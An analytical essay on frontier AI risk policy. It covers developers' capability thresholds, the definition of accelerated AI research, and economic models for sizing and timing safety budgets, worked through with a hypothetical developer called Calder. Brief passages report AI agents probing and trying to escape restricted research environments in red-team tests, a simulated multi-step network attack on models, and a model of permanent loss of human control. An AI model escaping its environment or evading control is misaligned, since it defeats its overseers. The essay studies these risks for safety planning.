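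Rules that depend on events suit jumps that arrive with new models. But Google DeepMind's rule for later versions only works if the company first notices the new abilities. The company relies on automated benchmarks, which may run whenever a stage of training ends, so the rule's protection depends on how sensitive those benchmarks are. The EU Code also includes lighter tests, at trigger points that a developer can define by time, training computation, stage of development or the number of people with access. This comes closest to testing at whichever comes first, the event or the date, which is the approach that the interval formula and its failures support.

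A schedule for reports is also different from a schedule for tests. Anthropic's risk reports may describe its models as they stood 30 days before publication, and the next report may come six months later, so an outsider could be relying on seven-month-old information just before it appears. In that time, models improve by about 9 points at the earlier AECI pace and about 17 at METR's central estimate. The 30-day rule shortens the delay for riskier internal models, but those 30 days start only when Anthropic decides that a model qualifies.

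The EU Code also requires developers to define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that their model has not reached, so they must decide on the next danger threshold before a model reaches it. Anthropic's lack of a threshold for cyberattacks shows why this is useful. In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in 2 out of 10 attempts. OpenAI classed the model as "High" and applied the safeguards that its framework required. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed the same attack in 6 out of 10 attempts and met OpenAI's definition of "High", but it triggered no part of Anthropic's policy, so Anthropic's decision to restrict access to the model was voluntary.

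Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum under which any complete success on this attack, with a budget of 100 million tokens, would trigger stronger safeguards. This rule would have treated the two companies alike but given no advance warning, because Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0 out of 10 and the next model in the comparison scored 6. Ten failures in a row show, with 95% confidence, only that the success rate is below 26%. An alarm based on completed steps would go off earlier.

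The danger threshold can also depend on how a developer releases a model. Anterola and colleagues calculate expected harm by multiplying the number of attacks, the chance that each succeeds, and the damage from a success, then scale the result by how widely people can use the model. On their illustrative figures, the most advanced models exceeded the acceptable level when open to the public but fell clearly below it when used only internally. A developer could therefore set a lower alarm level for public release than for internal use. In biology, they found too little evidence to set any number.

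### Defining a doubled pace of research

The danger threshold for automated AI research is a rate of progress, and it has been the hardest threshold to define. When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it referred to AI compressing two years of progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the pace of AI progress or the productivity of researchers. In April the company said it meant the pace of progress.

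Gains in researchers' output and in the pace of progress can differ widely, because computation also limits research. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started from Anthropic's report that its staff were merging eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. Using standard economic assumptions, Kwa inferred that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output, although others at METR disagreed. Even if Kwa is right, that increase does not meet a threshold based on the pace of progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* criticised Anthropic for not explaining how its staff surveys related to a doubled pace. Anthropic's figures implied that the surveyed productivity gain would have to be about fortyfold for the pace to double, whereas a public model from another group suggested that speeding up research labour about eightfold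 would be enough.

In July, Anthropic changed the definition again to deal with another problem. AI might be making progress much faster than it would otherwise be while other factors slow it down, so that the overall pace stays flat. Anthropic decided that this would not count, because the threshold is meant to detect the start of a self-reinforcing acceleration. The current definition has three parts:

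1. Anthropic observes or expects twice the rate of progress, compared both with the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and with the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help.
2. Automation could plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling.
3. If the trend continues, even greater acceleration seems likely.

A model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost would also meet the threshold.

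Anterola and colleagues show that OpenAI's "Critical" level, five times the 2024 pace for several months, can amount to the same extra progress as a doubled pace for a year, though it sounds far more demanding. A doubled pace for a year brings 24 months of progress in 12, a gain of 12 months. A fivefold pace for three months brings 15 months of progress in three, also a gain of 12. They propose the fivefold version as a common minimum because reaching it takes more advanced AI. It would make a poor alarm level, though, because three months at five times the earlier AECI pace adds almost 20 points, more than the whole 13-point margin.

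A precise definition still left room for disagreement. Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration below a factor of 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated that the figures in Anthropic's private version implied a factor of 1.97. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by then. Mowshowitz notes that METR researcher Ajeya Cotra, after METR's later assessment, read the evidence as showing that they had.

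On 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". It said it had not based the decision on what it had observed in current models. A day earlier, it had published an assessment that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this conclusion uncertain. As Zinner points out, both statements can be true, because the assessment covers a single model and the announcement concerns where Anthropic expects its research to go.

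The words "or expect" provide a safety margin. By the time a developer observes a doubled pace, it has already done the research behind it. In its October filing, Anthropic warned investors that it might recognise a significant acceleration only afterwards, and on 2 November it added in a filing that this had already happened. Acting on a forecast gives the company time to prepare before the faster models arrive.

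The drawback is that outsiders cannot check the forecast, because Anthropic did not disclose which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. Its redactions also prevented METR from publishing forecasts for future models. Outsiders therefore cannot judge from the public record whether the company acted early or late.

Before acting, a planner that uses a forecast as an alarm should record the predicted index score, the date, the range of uncertainty and the probability at which it will respond. Calder, for example, could commit to starting its safeguards once it estimates at least a 10% chance that a model will reach 70 within the next 12 months, the time covered by its test interval and lead time. At a rate of 0.23 jumps a year, the chance is already that high if at least half of all jumps would carry its models from the current trend to 70. An outside reviewer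 could later compare the forecast with the scores, even if the reasons behind the forecast had to stay confidential.

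## Sizing the safety budget when the danger point is unknown

So far Calder has treated its danger threshold, a score of 70, as a known number. In practice, a developer can only estimate the score at which severe harm becomes possible. Suppose Calder believes the real danger point is equally likely to be any score from 60 to 80. Its official threshold is then the middle of that range, and its current model, which scores 60, is already at the bottom.

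Economists have studied this kind of problem since the 1970s, mostly for fisheries, lakes and the climate. A fishing fleet earns more by catching more, but this shrinks the fish population, which may then suddenly collapse. The fleet must decide how much income to give up to make a collapse less likely, much as an AI developer must decide how much to spend on safety. The economists' models fall into two families, which can lead to opposite recommendations.

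### Random hazards and hidden thresholds

In a hazard model, disaster strikes at random, at some rate per year. A forest can burn in any year, even if its owner changes nothing. In a hidden-threshold model, disaster happens only when someone crosses a fixed line whose location is unknown. For example, seawater flows into a coastal aquifer if farmers pump out too much water. Tsur and Zemel (2012), in *Dynamic and stochastic analysis of environmental and natural resources*, attribute the uncertainty to real randomness in the forest and to ignorance of the line's location in the aquifer.

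The two families of models differ on the risk a planner faces when the planner changes nothing. A forest with a 5% yearly hazard rate has a 39% chance of burning within ten years, whatever its owner does. Farmers who keep the water at a level it has already reached face no risk, because that level has proved safe.

AI developers probably face both kinds of danger. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models both, as risk per gain in capability and risk per month. Training a stronger model may cross a hidden threshold, and a finished model remains hazardous because users may find a better way to exploit it. A year without an accident is therefore weaker evidence of safety for Calder than for the farmers.

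### When a threat justifies caution

Suppose a fishery has a constant hazard rate λ of total collapse. The fleet receives its income from year *t* only if the collapse hasn't happened by then, which has probability e^(−λ*t*). Economists also discount future income at an interest rate *r*, which multiplies it by e^(−*rt*). Together these give

weight on income in year *t* = e^(−(*r* + λ)*t*)

so the hazard has the same effect as a higher interest rate. With both rates at 5%, $1 million in ten years' time is worth $368,000 today, compared with $607,000 if there were no risk of collapse. The threat therefore encourages the fleet to catch more fish now.

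William Reed's 1988 model of a fishery added an opposing effect. If a larger fish population is less likely to collapse, catching less reduces the risk. Reed found that the risk of collapse could justify either more fishing or less, depending on which effect was stronger. *The Conservation and Exploitation of Vulnerable Resources* (Reed and Echavarria Heras, 1992) describes the technique that made such models solvable. It treats the probability of having survived so far as another quantity that changes over time, so the rest of the problem no longer involves chance.

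*Optimal Management with Potential Regime Shifts* (Polasky, de Zeeuw and Wagener, 2010) changes the outcome of the shift so that the fish survive but reproduce more slowly. It compares this outcome with total collapse, first with a constant hazard and then with one that falls as the population grows.

To illustrate the results with their growth curve, let *s* be the fish population as a share of the most the water can support, and let it grow by *s*(1 − *s*) a year. The fleet should leave fish in the water until one more fish would add less to growth than the interest rate. One more fish adds 1 − 2*s* to growth, so at 5% interest the best population with no threat is 47.5%. The table gives the best population under each threat. The constant hazard is 5% a year, and the variable one is 0.1 × (1 − *s*), which is also 5% when the population is at half its maximum. After the slower-growth shift,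 the water supports only three-quarters as many fish.

| What the shift does | Constant hazard | Hazard that falls as the population grows |
|---|---|---|
| Total collapse | 45% (more fishing) | 59% (less fishing) |
| Slower growth | 47.5% (no change) | 50% (less fishing) |

The 59% depends on how strongly the population affects the hazard. If the hazard fell only a tenth as steeply as the population grew, the best population would be 46%, below the 47.5% for a fishery under no threat. Polasky and colleagues therefore call this case ambiguous. In their model, caution is always best when the shift only slows growth and the fleet can influence the hazard.

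If the shift would slow growth and its hazard is constant, the best catch beforehand stays the same even though the threat is real. The fleet cannot make the shift less likely and can adjust its catch afterwards, so cutting back early would only lose income.

Pollution can be different, because early restraint may reduce the damage even if it cannot prevent the shift. *Regime Shifts and Uncertainty in Pollution Control* (de Zeeuw and Zemel, 2012) models damage that rises with the square of the pollution, and a shift that makes every level of pollution more harmful. Even a constant hazard, which restraint cannot lower, then justifies polluting less, because accumulated pollution will do more harm after the shift. But if the shift is instead a "doomsday" event that destroys all value, a constant hazard justifies more pollution, because a polluted world has less value to lose.

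The case for caution therefore depends on whether restraint reduces the chance of disaster or the damage it does. Otherwise, the threat is at most a reason to take the money sooner. Suppose Calder believes that an accident at a rival would shut down the whole industry, whatever Calder does. It then faces something like a doomsday event with a constant hazard, and it has a commercial interest in selling as much as it can before the accident. A government would reach a different answer because it could lower the hazard at every company.

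Greater uncertainty doesn't always call for greater caution. Polasky and colleagues describe a model by Brozović and Schlenker in which random shocks can push an ecosystem over a threshold. As the shocks grow, the best policy first becomes more cautious. Once they are very large, restraint hardly changes the chance of crossing the threshold and is no longer worthwhile.

### Staying put, moving on and turning back

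*Accounting for global warming risks* (Tsur and Zemel, 1996) models a manager who chooses how much greenhouse gas to emit when some unknown level of pollution would trigger a harmful event. Without this threat, the manager should move towards a single best level of pollution from any starting point. With the threat, if pollution is already anywhere within a certain range, the best policy is to hold it steady by emitting only as much as nature removes.

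This happens because raising pollution might cross the threshold, while lowering it gives up income without reducing the risk, since the current level has already proved safe. Below the range, the gains from more pollution justify the risk, and above it, pollution is too high even if there is no threshold.

As a simplified example, suppose the danger point is equally likely to lie in any of ten steps, each step earns $3 billion, and crossing the danger point costs $20 billion. The first step has a 1 in 10 chance of crossing it, so its expected cost is $2 billion and it is worth taking. The risk rises with each safe step because the danger point must lie in one of the steps that remain. The second step therefore has a 1 in 9 chance of crossing it and an expected cost of $2.2 billion. The expected cost is $2.5 billion for the third step, $2.9 billion for the fourth and $3.3 billion for the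 fifth, which is more than the step earns, so the developer should stop after four.

In *Watch Your Step*, Lemoine and Traeger (2014) added a hidden tipping threshold to a numerical model of the climate and the economy. They assumed that each possible step in temperature was equally likely to cause tipping (Wiskich, 2019). The policymaker in the model learns which temperatures are safe by observing how the climate responds in each period. The possibility of tipping raised the optimal carbon tax by an amount that grew over time, and lowered the optimal peak temperature by up to 0.5°C. The optimal policy before tipping also depended on what kind of change tipping would bring.

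Delay is much more expensive when there are several thresholds and crossing one affects the others. *Economics of tipping the climate dominoes* (Lemoine and Traeger, 2016) reports that such interacting thresholds nearly doubled the best carbon tax today and raised the cost of waiting until mid-century by nearly 150%. AI dangers may interact too. For example, a model good at cyberattacks could help someone steal the files of a model good at biology.

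A manager may also wrongly conclude that no threshold exists. Boettiger, Mangel and Munch (2014), in *Avoiding tipping points in fisheries management through Gaussian Process Dynamic Programming*, simulated fish populations that had a tipping point and gave a manager 40 observations. In their detailed example, the data came from the safe region, where models with and without a tipping point fit about equally well. Standard statistical tests favour simpler models, so they selected one without a tipping point, and the resulting catches guaranteed extinction. A method that became less certain further from the data performed nearly as well as knowing the true model. Calder's unbroken record of safe releases also comes from the safe region, so it provides little evidence about scores above 60.

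### When caution stops paying

In more recent models, caution is no longer the best policy under some conditions. To (2026), in *Renewable Natural Resources, Regime Shift and Hysteresis*, considers a fish population that has already fallen below a known tipping point. If the population is only slightly below it, it is worth fishing very little until the population recovers. If the population is far below it and the income lost by fishing less is large, recovery would take too long and the best policy is to accept the poorer fishery. Recovery is harder if the population has to rise well above the level at which it collapsed, a pattern that To sees in the north-west Atlantic cod fishery, which collapsed in the early 1990s.

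A developer has reason to spend on safety before its model reaches the danger threshold, even if it does not know where that threshold is. Once a model's files have leaked, the developer cannot recall them, and later restraint would not undo the leak.

Short-sighted managers may also fail to take precautions. In a 2023 model by Arvaniti and colleagues, a threshold gives the manager a reason for caution, but the manager gives extra weight to the present and cannot commit to a future policy. Together these always outweigh the reason for caution, so the manager takes no precautions. A developer can partly protect itself against this by fixing its alarm levels in advance and giving someone else the authority to enforce them.

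*A Class of Singular Control Problems with Tipping Points* (Décamps, Gensbittel and colleagues, 2026) considers a hidden threshold when the reserve a manager draws on also fluctuates randomly. The manager must track both the reserve's current level and its lowest level so far. There is no immediate danger while the reserve is above that low. At the low, a random drop can push it across the threshold even if the manager extracts nothing.

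Depending on the figures, the manager should then let the reserve recover, take out a lump sum first, or extract extremely fast and stop as soon as the system tips. The third policy applies when the manager would like to take a large amount at once, but only if this didn't cross the tipping point. Since nobody knows where that point is, extracting very fast is the nearest available option. This can make economic sense for a resource that keeps some value after tipping, but it would be a terrible way to find the danger point of an AI model, where the first sign of crossing it might be the disaster itself. Décamps and colleagues also cite models in which the catastrophe comes some time after the tipping point is crossed, so a manager could pass it without noticing.

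### Three small steps or one large jump

Calder's uncertain range, from 60 to 80, contains ten ordinary steps of 2 points. Three normal models would take it from 60 to 66. The chance that they all stay below the danger point is

9/10 × 8/9 × 7/8 = 7/10

so the chance of crossing it is 30%. A single jump of 6 points covers the same three steps and also has a 30% chance of crossing it. Gradual progress does not reduce this chance by itself. It is safer only if it brings a warning or gives Calder time to prepare.

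Suppose Calder tests each model before training the next one, and the test has a 50% chance of revealing a danger point that lies within the next 2 points. If Calder stops whenever a test reveals one, the chance of crossing the danger point in three normal steps falls from 30% to 15%. Before a 6-point jump, the same test can reveal a danger point only within the first 2 points, so the chance falls only from 30% to 25%.

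Time to prepare helps in a similar way. If Calder starts building its safeguards today, they will be ready in the ninth month, just as the third normal model arrives. Only the first two models, which together have a 20% chance of crossing the danger point, will arrive before the safeguards. If the jump comes in the third month, Calder will face the full 30% chance without safeguards.

| Outcome (invented figures) | Three normal models | One 6-point jump in the third month |
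|---|---|---|
| Chance of crossing the danger point | 30% | 30% |
| Chance of crossing with the test | 15% | 25% |
| Chance of crossing without safeguards in place | 20% | 30% |
| Chance of crossing without safeguards, with the test | 10% | 25% |
| Average distance past the danger point if Calder crosses it and stops | 1 point | 3 points |

The last row matters if harm increases with ability. A developer that moves in small steps and notices when it crosses the danger point ends up just past it, while a jump can carry it much further.

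By the same arithmetic, the original plan of waiting six months would let four models arrive before the safeguards, with a 40% chance that at least one crosses the danger point. Starting today halves that chance to 20%, even if progress remains perfectly smooth. Uncertainty about the danger point is therefore a reason to start early, whether or not capabilities jump.

### A formula for the budget

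The fishery models show when caution is worthwhile, but Calder also needs an amount. Suppose that without a safety programme there is a probability *p* of a loss *L* this year, and that spending *s* lowers the probability to *p*e^(−*ks*). The constant *k* measures how effective the spending is. The total expected cost is then

cost = *s* + *pL*e^(−*ks*)

Calder should keep spending as long as another dollar reduces the expected loss by more than a dollar. The two are equal when *kpL*e^(−*ks*) = 1, which gives

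best budget = ln(*kpL*)/*k*

Suppose the loss is $100 billion, the probability is 1%, and *k* is 0.02 per million dollars. Without any spending, the expected loss is $1 billion. The first million dollars reduces it by about $20 million, but each further million does less. The best budget is ln(20)/0.02, or about $150 million. Spending that much lowers the probability from 1% to 0.05% and leaves an expected loss of $50 million, so the total cost is $200 million instead of $1 billion. These figures count harm to everyone, which is why they are much larger than the $100 million a year that Calder used for undetected exposure when it set its test dates.

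If *p* doubles to 2%, the best budget rises to $184 million. The increase is small because, at this value of *k*, every $35 million halves the probability, so another $35 million offsets the doubling.

Calder's 20.6% yearly chance of a jump would mean a 1% chance of loss if about one jump in twenty led to such a loss. With the earlier estimate of a 9.5% yearly chance of a jump, the best budget would have been only about $39 million lower.

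The best budget is more sensitive to *k*, the effectiveness of spending, than to *p* or *L*. Near the $150 million result, a 1% rise in *k* lowers the best budget by about $1 million, while a 1% rise in *p* or *L* raises it by about $0.5 million. The possible range of *k* is also very wide.

| *k* per million dollars | Spending that halves the probability | Best budget | Probability that remains |
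|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | $693 million | $0 | 1% |
| 0.002 | $347 million | $347 million | 0.5% |
| 0.005 | $139 million | $322 million | 0.2% |
| 0.01 | $69 million | $230 million | 0.1% |
| 0.02 | $35 million | $150 million | 0.05% |
| 0.04 | $17 million | $92 million | 0.025% |
| 0.1 | $7 million | $46 million | 0.01% |

The best budget is small when safety work is very effective, because a little spending achieves a lot. As the work becomes less effective, the best budget rises to a peak of $368 million and then drops quickly to zero. It reaches zero when *kpL* is 1, because even the first dollar then saves no more than a dollar. Two planners who agree about the danger can therefore choose very different budgets if they disagree about how effective safety work is, and a planner can choose a very low budget out of either great confidence in the work or a belief that it isn't worth funding.

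Nobody has measured *k* well. A developer can estimate it roughly from experiments on its own safeguards. If $10 million of new monitoring cut the success rate of simulated attacks from 8% to 6.5%, then *k* would be ln(8/6.5)/10, or about 0.02. But simulated attacks cover only part of the danger, and the next $10 million may achieve less because developers tend to fix the easiest problems first.

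It can be worth paying for a study to estimate *k* before setting the budget. Suppose Calder thinks *k* is equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.04. The best single budget is then $164 million, with an expected total cost of $262 million. If Calder knew the true value before setting the budget, the expected total cost would be $224 million. A study that revealed the true value would therefore be worth up to $38 million, almost a quarter of the budget. Any real study would leave some uncertainty, but one that costs a few million dollars could easily pay for itself.

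The formula assumes that enough money could remove all the risk. If safety work can address only half of it, the best budget falls to $115 million, and a 0.5% chance of disaster remains no matter how much Calder spends. Calder can reduce that remaining risk only by changing what it builds or releases.

The result also depends on whose losses are counted. If Calder considers only its own shareholders, who can lose no more than the company is worth, *L* might be $5 billion instead of $100 billion. Then *kpL* is 1 and the best budget is zero, so a company can apply the formula correctly and still spend nothing on a danger that would justify $150 million if losses to society were included.

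### Charles Jones's estimate

The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, asked how much a whole society should spend. In the model, a typical American divides income between consumption and reducing a one-time risk that AI kills everyone. The risk arrives at the end of a set period, ten years in the main case, and spending lowers it according to

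remaining risk = (1 − φ)δ + φδe^(−α*x*)

Here δ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of that risk that spending can remove, *x* is the spending, and α measures how effective it is. The second term has the same form as Calder's formula, with α in place of *k*.

In the main case, the starting risk is 1% and half of it is removable. Spending a full year's gross domestic product (GDP) would eliminate half of that removable part. Jones values a life at $10 million, a figure typical of American safety regulation and about 180 times yearly consumption per person, and gives no weight to future generations. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would lower the total risk from 1% to 0.67%.

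The result is so large because people value their lives at many times their yearly income. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000, which is more than annual US GDP per person. Jones also compares AI with Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3% and led Americans to give up nearly 4% of GDP by cutting economic activity. The comparison shows that societies will pay large sums to avoid deaths, though Jones accepts that it is limited and that 4% may not have been the right amount.

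The estimate varies widely with the assumptions.

| Assumption that changes | Best yearly spending, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| None (main case) | 15.8% |
| Starting risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Starting risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Spending can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| The risk arrives in 5 years | 16.9% |
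| The risk arrives in 20 years | 10.2% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

The best amount to spend falls if the spending becomes either more or less effective, as in Calder's table. In the main case, the first dollar spent brings about three dollars of benefit, so if spending were about a third as effective, the best amount would fall to zero.

To allow for this uncertainty, Jones ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random from wide ranges, including a starting risk between 0% and 2%. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%. When the starting risk could be as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7% and the share of runs in which it was zero fell to 13%. Gilson (2026) puts 1% of American GDP at more than $310 billion a year and quotes Jones as saying the right number is "way bigger than anything we're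 spending now".

The weakest part of the estimate is the effectiveness of spending, which Jones assumes without direct evidence. In the main case, halving the removable risk takes a year of American output, about $31 trillion, while in Calder's example $35 million is enough to halve the probability of a loss. The two examples concern different dangers, but the nearly millionfold difference shows how little anyone knows about this number. The 8.1% average also partly reflects the ranges Jones chose, so it is not a forecast of what safety work would achieve.

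It is also unclear whether anyone could usefully spend the nearly $5 trillion a year that the main case implies. The model allows society to spend that much from the first year at the same effectiveness. But safety work needs trained researchers, computing power and time, so such a sudden increase would probably buy much less than the curve suggests. This objection is weaker against a budget that starts small and grows.

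The model takes AI's arrival as given, so it doesn't consider slowing development. If delay reduced the risk more cheaply than spending did, the best amount to spend would be lower. But the model makes its estimate too low by leaving out any benefit of safety spending beyond preventing extinction, such as preventing smaller disasters, and by using a starting risk well below the 5% or 10% that the median researcher gave in a survey Jones cites.

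Even if the estimate of 1% of GDP is right for society, it does not follow that a single company should spend even 1% of its revenue. Jones told Gilson that the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each developer keeps racing because it believes that the race will continue without it and that it is safer than its rivals. As one remedy, Jones suggests taxing the specialised chips that AI systems run on and using the proceeds to fund safety research. Such a tax would make every developer contribute, including one like Calder whose own best budget is zero.

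## Deciding what to spend early, later and only after an alarm

Calder's illustrative safety budget is about $150 million for the year. Calder can spend that money now, wait until its next models exist, or hold some back until an alarm goes off.

### The case for waiting

The main reason to wait is that the further off a danger is, the harder it is to see what form it will take. The philosopher Toby Ord calls this nearsightedness in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). Someone who spends ten years on one approach to AI safety may find that the danger lay elsewhere, or that other researchers would have solved the problem anyway. Ord thought it plausible that specific research done early has less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later.

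That estimate was for dangers 25 to 35 years away. Calder expects to reach its danger threshold in fifteen months, so it can foresee much more, but it still doesn't know which training method its next models will use.

Waiting also gives researchers better models to study. Bostrom (2026) models the best time to develop superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), counting only the interests of people who already exist. Under many of the assumptions the paper tries, the best plan is to reach the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. During the pause, researchers could test the real system. Bostrom warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

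A newer reason to wait is that AI can do some of the safety work. In September 2026 OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted research environments. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found previously unknown software flaws and misconfigured services, and OpenAI fixed them. But Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that, on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, OpenAI's agents needed human help in more than half of their successes. After a jump, the most capable model available for safety work may also be one that nobody trusts yet.

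### The case for spending early

Ord gives four reasons to do some work early. Discovering that a plan is heading in the wrong direction is more useful the sooner it happens. Skills and better organisation last, so early improvements help for longer. Early work can attract money and people for later work, which Ord thought could multiply its value tenfold. Finally, some work has to be done in sequence, and adding people later doesn't make up for lost time. Ord was least certain about this reason, but it matters most to Calder, whose safeguards take nine months.

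Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, adds that early dangers deserve more attention than their probability suggests, because fewer people will have had time to work on them. The paper compares the value of an extra unit of work aimed at AI that arrives soon with one aimed at AI that arrives later:

value of "soon" work ÷ value of "later" work = (*p*ₛ/*p*ₗ) × (*n*ₛ/*n*ₗ) × (*r*ₗ/*r*ₛ)

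Here *p* is the probability of each case, *n* is how relevant today's work would be to it, and *r* is the total work done by the time people need a solution. The last ratio is inverted because work has diminishing returns. When nobody knows how hard a problem is, Cotton-Barratt expects the chance of solving it to rise with the logarithm of the work done, so each extra unit of work raises that chance by an amount proportional to 1/*r*.

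Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute gave median estimates that AI was 0.22 times as likely to arrive within 20 years as in the following fifty, that current work was 1.5 times as relevant to the early case, and that the later case would receive ten times as much work. Multiplying these ratios gives 3.3, so work on the early case was about three times as valuable. In a second model, where work attracts further work, the result was 0.66, so work on the later case was more valuable. Cotton-Barratt designed the two models to err in opposite directions and concluded that neither kind of work was vastly better. Most of the inputs came from only five people, whose estimates of how many times more work the later case would receive ranged from 1.4 to 30.

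Calder can use the first formula to compare a jump 4.5 months from now with its smooth trend, which reaches the danger threshold in the fifteenth month. With a 16% chance of a jump in the next nine months, the early case is about 0.19 times as likely as the later one. If work accumulates steadily, 3.3 times as much will have been done by the time the later case arrives. Assuming today's work is equally relevant to both, an hour spent on the early case is therefore worth about 0.63 times as much as an hour spent on the later one (0.19 × 3.3). Calder rarely has to choose between them, because most of its safeguards would help in both.

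### What a delay costs

Suppose Calder waits six months before building its safeguards, but starts immediately if a jump comes first. A jump in the third month then leaves it unprotected for nine months instead of six. A jump in the eighth month leaves it unprotected for seven months instead of one, and a jump in the twelfth month for three months instead of none. Adding up the extra exposure over every possible date gives a simple result:

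expected extra exposure ≈ jump rate × waiting time × lead time

For Calder this is 0.23 × 0.5 × 0.75, or about 0.086 years. At Calder's earlier figure of $100 million a year for the cost of exposure, waiting costs about $9 million. The calculation ignores second jumps and assumes that every jump takes Calder past the danger point and that Calder keeps using the model. The cost would be much higher if it included everyone's losses, not just Calder's.

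Waiting is therefore worthwhile only if it saves more than about $9 million. If the safeguards cost $5 million a month to run, it easily could, because running them for six unnecessary months would cost $30 million. But Calder can avoid most of that expense by building the safeguards now and switching on the costly parts only when a model needs them, as long as switching them on takes days rather than months.

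The formula also shows which safeguards can wait. For a safeguard with a one-month lead time, a six-month delay costs only about $1 million. Refusal training for a particular model may be one of these, since it is quick and has to fit that model. Calder should start early on building secure research environments and recruiting specialists.

### How quickly a funder should spend

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models a similar choice for a funder, who can invest money or spend it on research and on influence over AI developers. In the model, the chance that AGI goes well rises along an S-shaped curve with the research and influence the funder has accumulated by the time AGI arrives. The table shows the model's recommended average share of the fund to spend each year from 2022 to 2030.

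| Median date for AGI | Safety is easy | Medium difficulty | Safety is hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | About 25% | About 30% | About 35% |
| 2040 | About 18% | About 12% | About 8% |
| 2050 | About 15% | About 10% | About 5% |

The funders that Cook and Corlouer had in mind were spending at most 3% a year. A harder problem is a reason to spend faster when time is short, but to save when there is more time. Saving is probably better then because small efforts achieve little until the funder can reach the steep part of the S-curve.

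Cook and Corlouer also consider a "fire alarm", a final period in which the funder knows exactly when AGI will arrive. Being able to spend 10% of the fund over six months after the alarm increased the plan's value (the probability of success, with later success counting for less) by 36%, and being able to spend 20% over a year increased it by 56%. The best plan also spent faster before the alarm than it would have without one, which they had not expected. So in this model, holding a reserve for the alarm is not a reason to spend less early on.

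Real alarms are much less useful than the imagined one, which is never wrong and gives the date. Only about 38% of Calder's alarms would be right. The model also has around 40 inputs, and Cook spent only a few minutes estimating some of them. Money saved for later may also be gone when the alarm goes off. More than half of the wealth behind the starting fund belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed the month after the paper appeared.

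### Gan's model of computing power

Gan asks when a developer should use its computing power for safety. He models the 18 months from when AI can automate programming to when it outperforms top human experts. At the start, 50% of the developer's compute goes to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. Total compute doubles every six months.

The danger is a permanent loss of human control over AI, with a hazard rate of

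hazard = (risk per month at this ability + risk per unit of new ability × speed of progress) × e^(−*S*)

*S* is the stock of safety knowledge. Because it scales down both kinds of risk, knowledge gained in the first month makes every later month safer. In the baseline, *S* grows by

0.086 × (½ + ½ × √(safety share ÷ 5%)) per month

With a 5% share, each month of research cuts all later hazard by about 8%. Doubling the share to 10% speeds up learning by only about a fifth, partly because half of the learning needs no dedicated compute. That half could come from studying models already in use, for example.

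More compute for safety must come from either customer service or capability research. Taking it from customers reduces their service but doesn't change when new capabilities arrive. Taking it from capability research slows progress, which gives researchers more time to learn about safety before each new level of ability. However, the developer also spends longer exposed at each level, and customers wait longer for better models.

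The table compares plans in which customers pay. The last three cost them the same total, equivalent to about two months of service.

| Plan | Safety's share of compute | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 5% throughout | 75% |
| Constant increase | 14.8% throughout | 57.7% |
| Two stages | 25.8%, then 5% | 52.1% |
| Twelve stages | Over a third at first, falling to 5% by the halfway point in ability | 51.0% |

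Spending more of the safety compute early therefore lowers the risk by almost 7 percentage points without making customers any worse off. The earlier knowledge is gained, the more of the danger it protects against, from nearly all of it early on to very little near the end. Customers also lose less when the developer takes a given share of compute from them early, before it has more chips and better models to serve them with.

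These percentages depend on assumed risks. Gan took the 75% starting risk from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would reduce the risk to 40%. With a starting risk of 25%, the same kind of plan reduces it to 14%. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*), where *H* is the cumulative hazard. The plan cuts *H* by about half in both cases, from 1.39 to 0.71 when the starting risk is 75% and from 0.29 to 0.15 when it is 25%. The model provides no evidence about how large the danger is, because the starting risk is an input, and the size of the cut depends on the assumed productivity of safety research.

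The conclusion that compute for extra safety work should come from serving customers is also fragile. With a budget of this size, it reverses if capability research uses more than 64% of compute. Gan calculates from Anthropic's accounts that at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than paying customers, although this includes free users. On those figures, the compute should come from slowing capability research.

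The conclusion that safety spending should come early is more robust, but it assumes that safety knowledge keeps its value and that the danger ends after 18 months. It also depends on how quickly AI improves safety research. If research productivity rises steadily with AI ability, the best plan can shift compute from customers to safety over time only if productivity more than triples during the period. A planner who wants to wait for AI to do safety research therefore needs to expect a large improvement soon.

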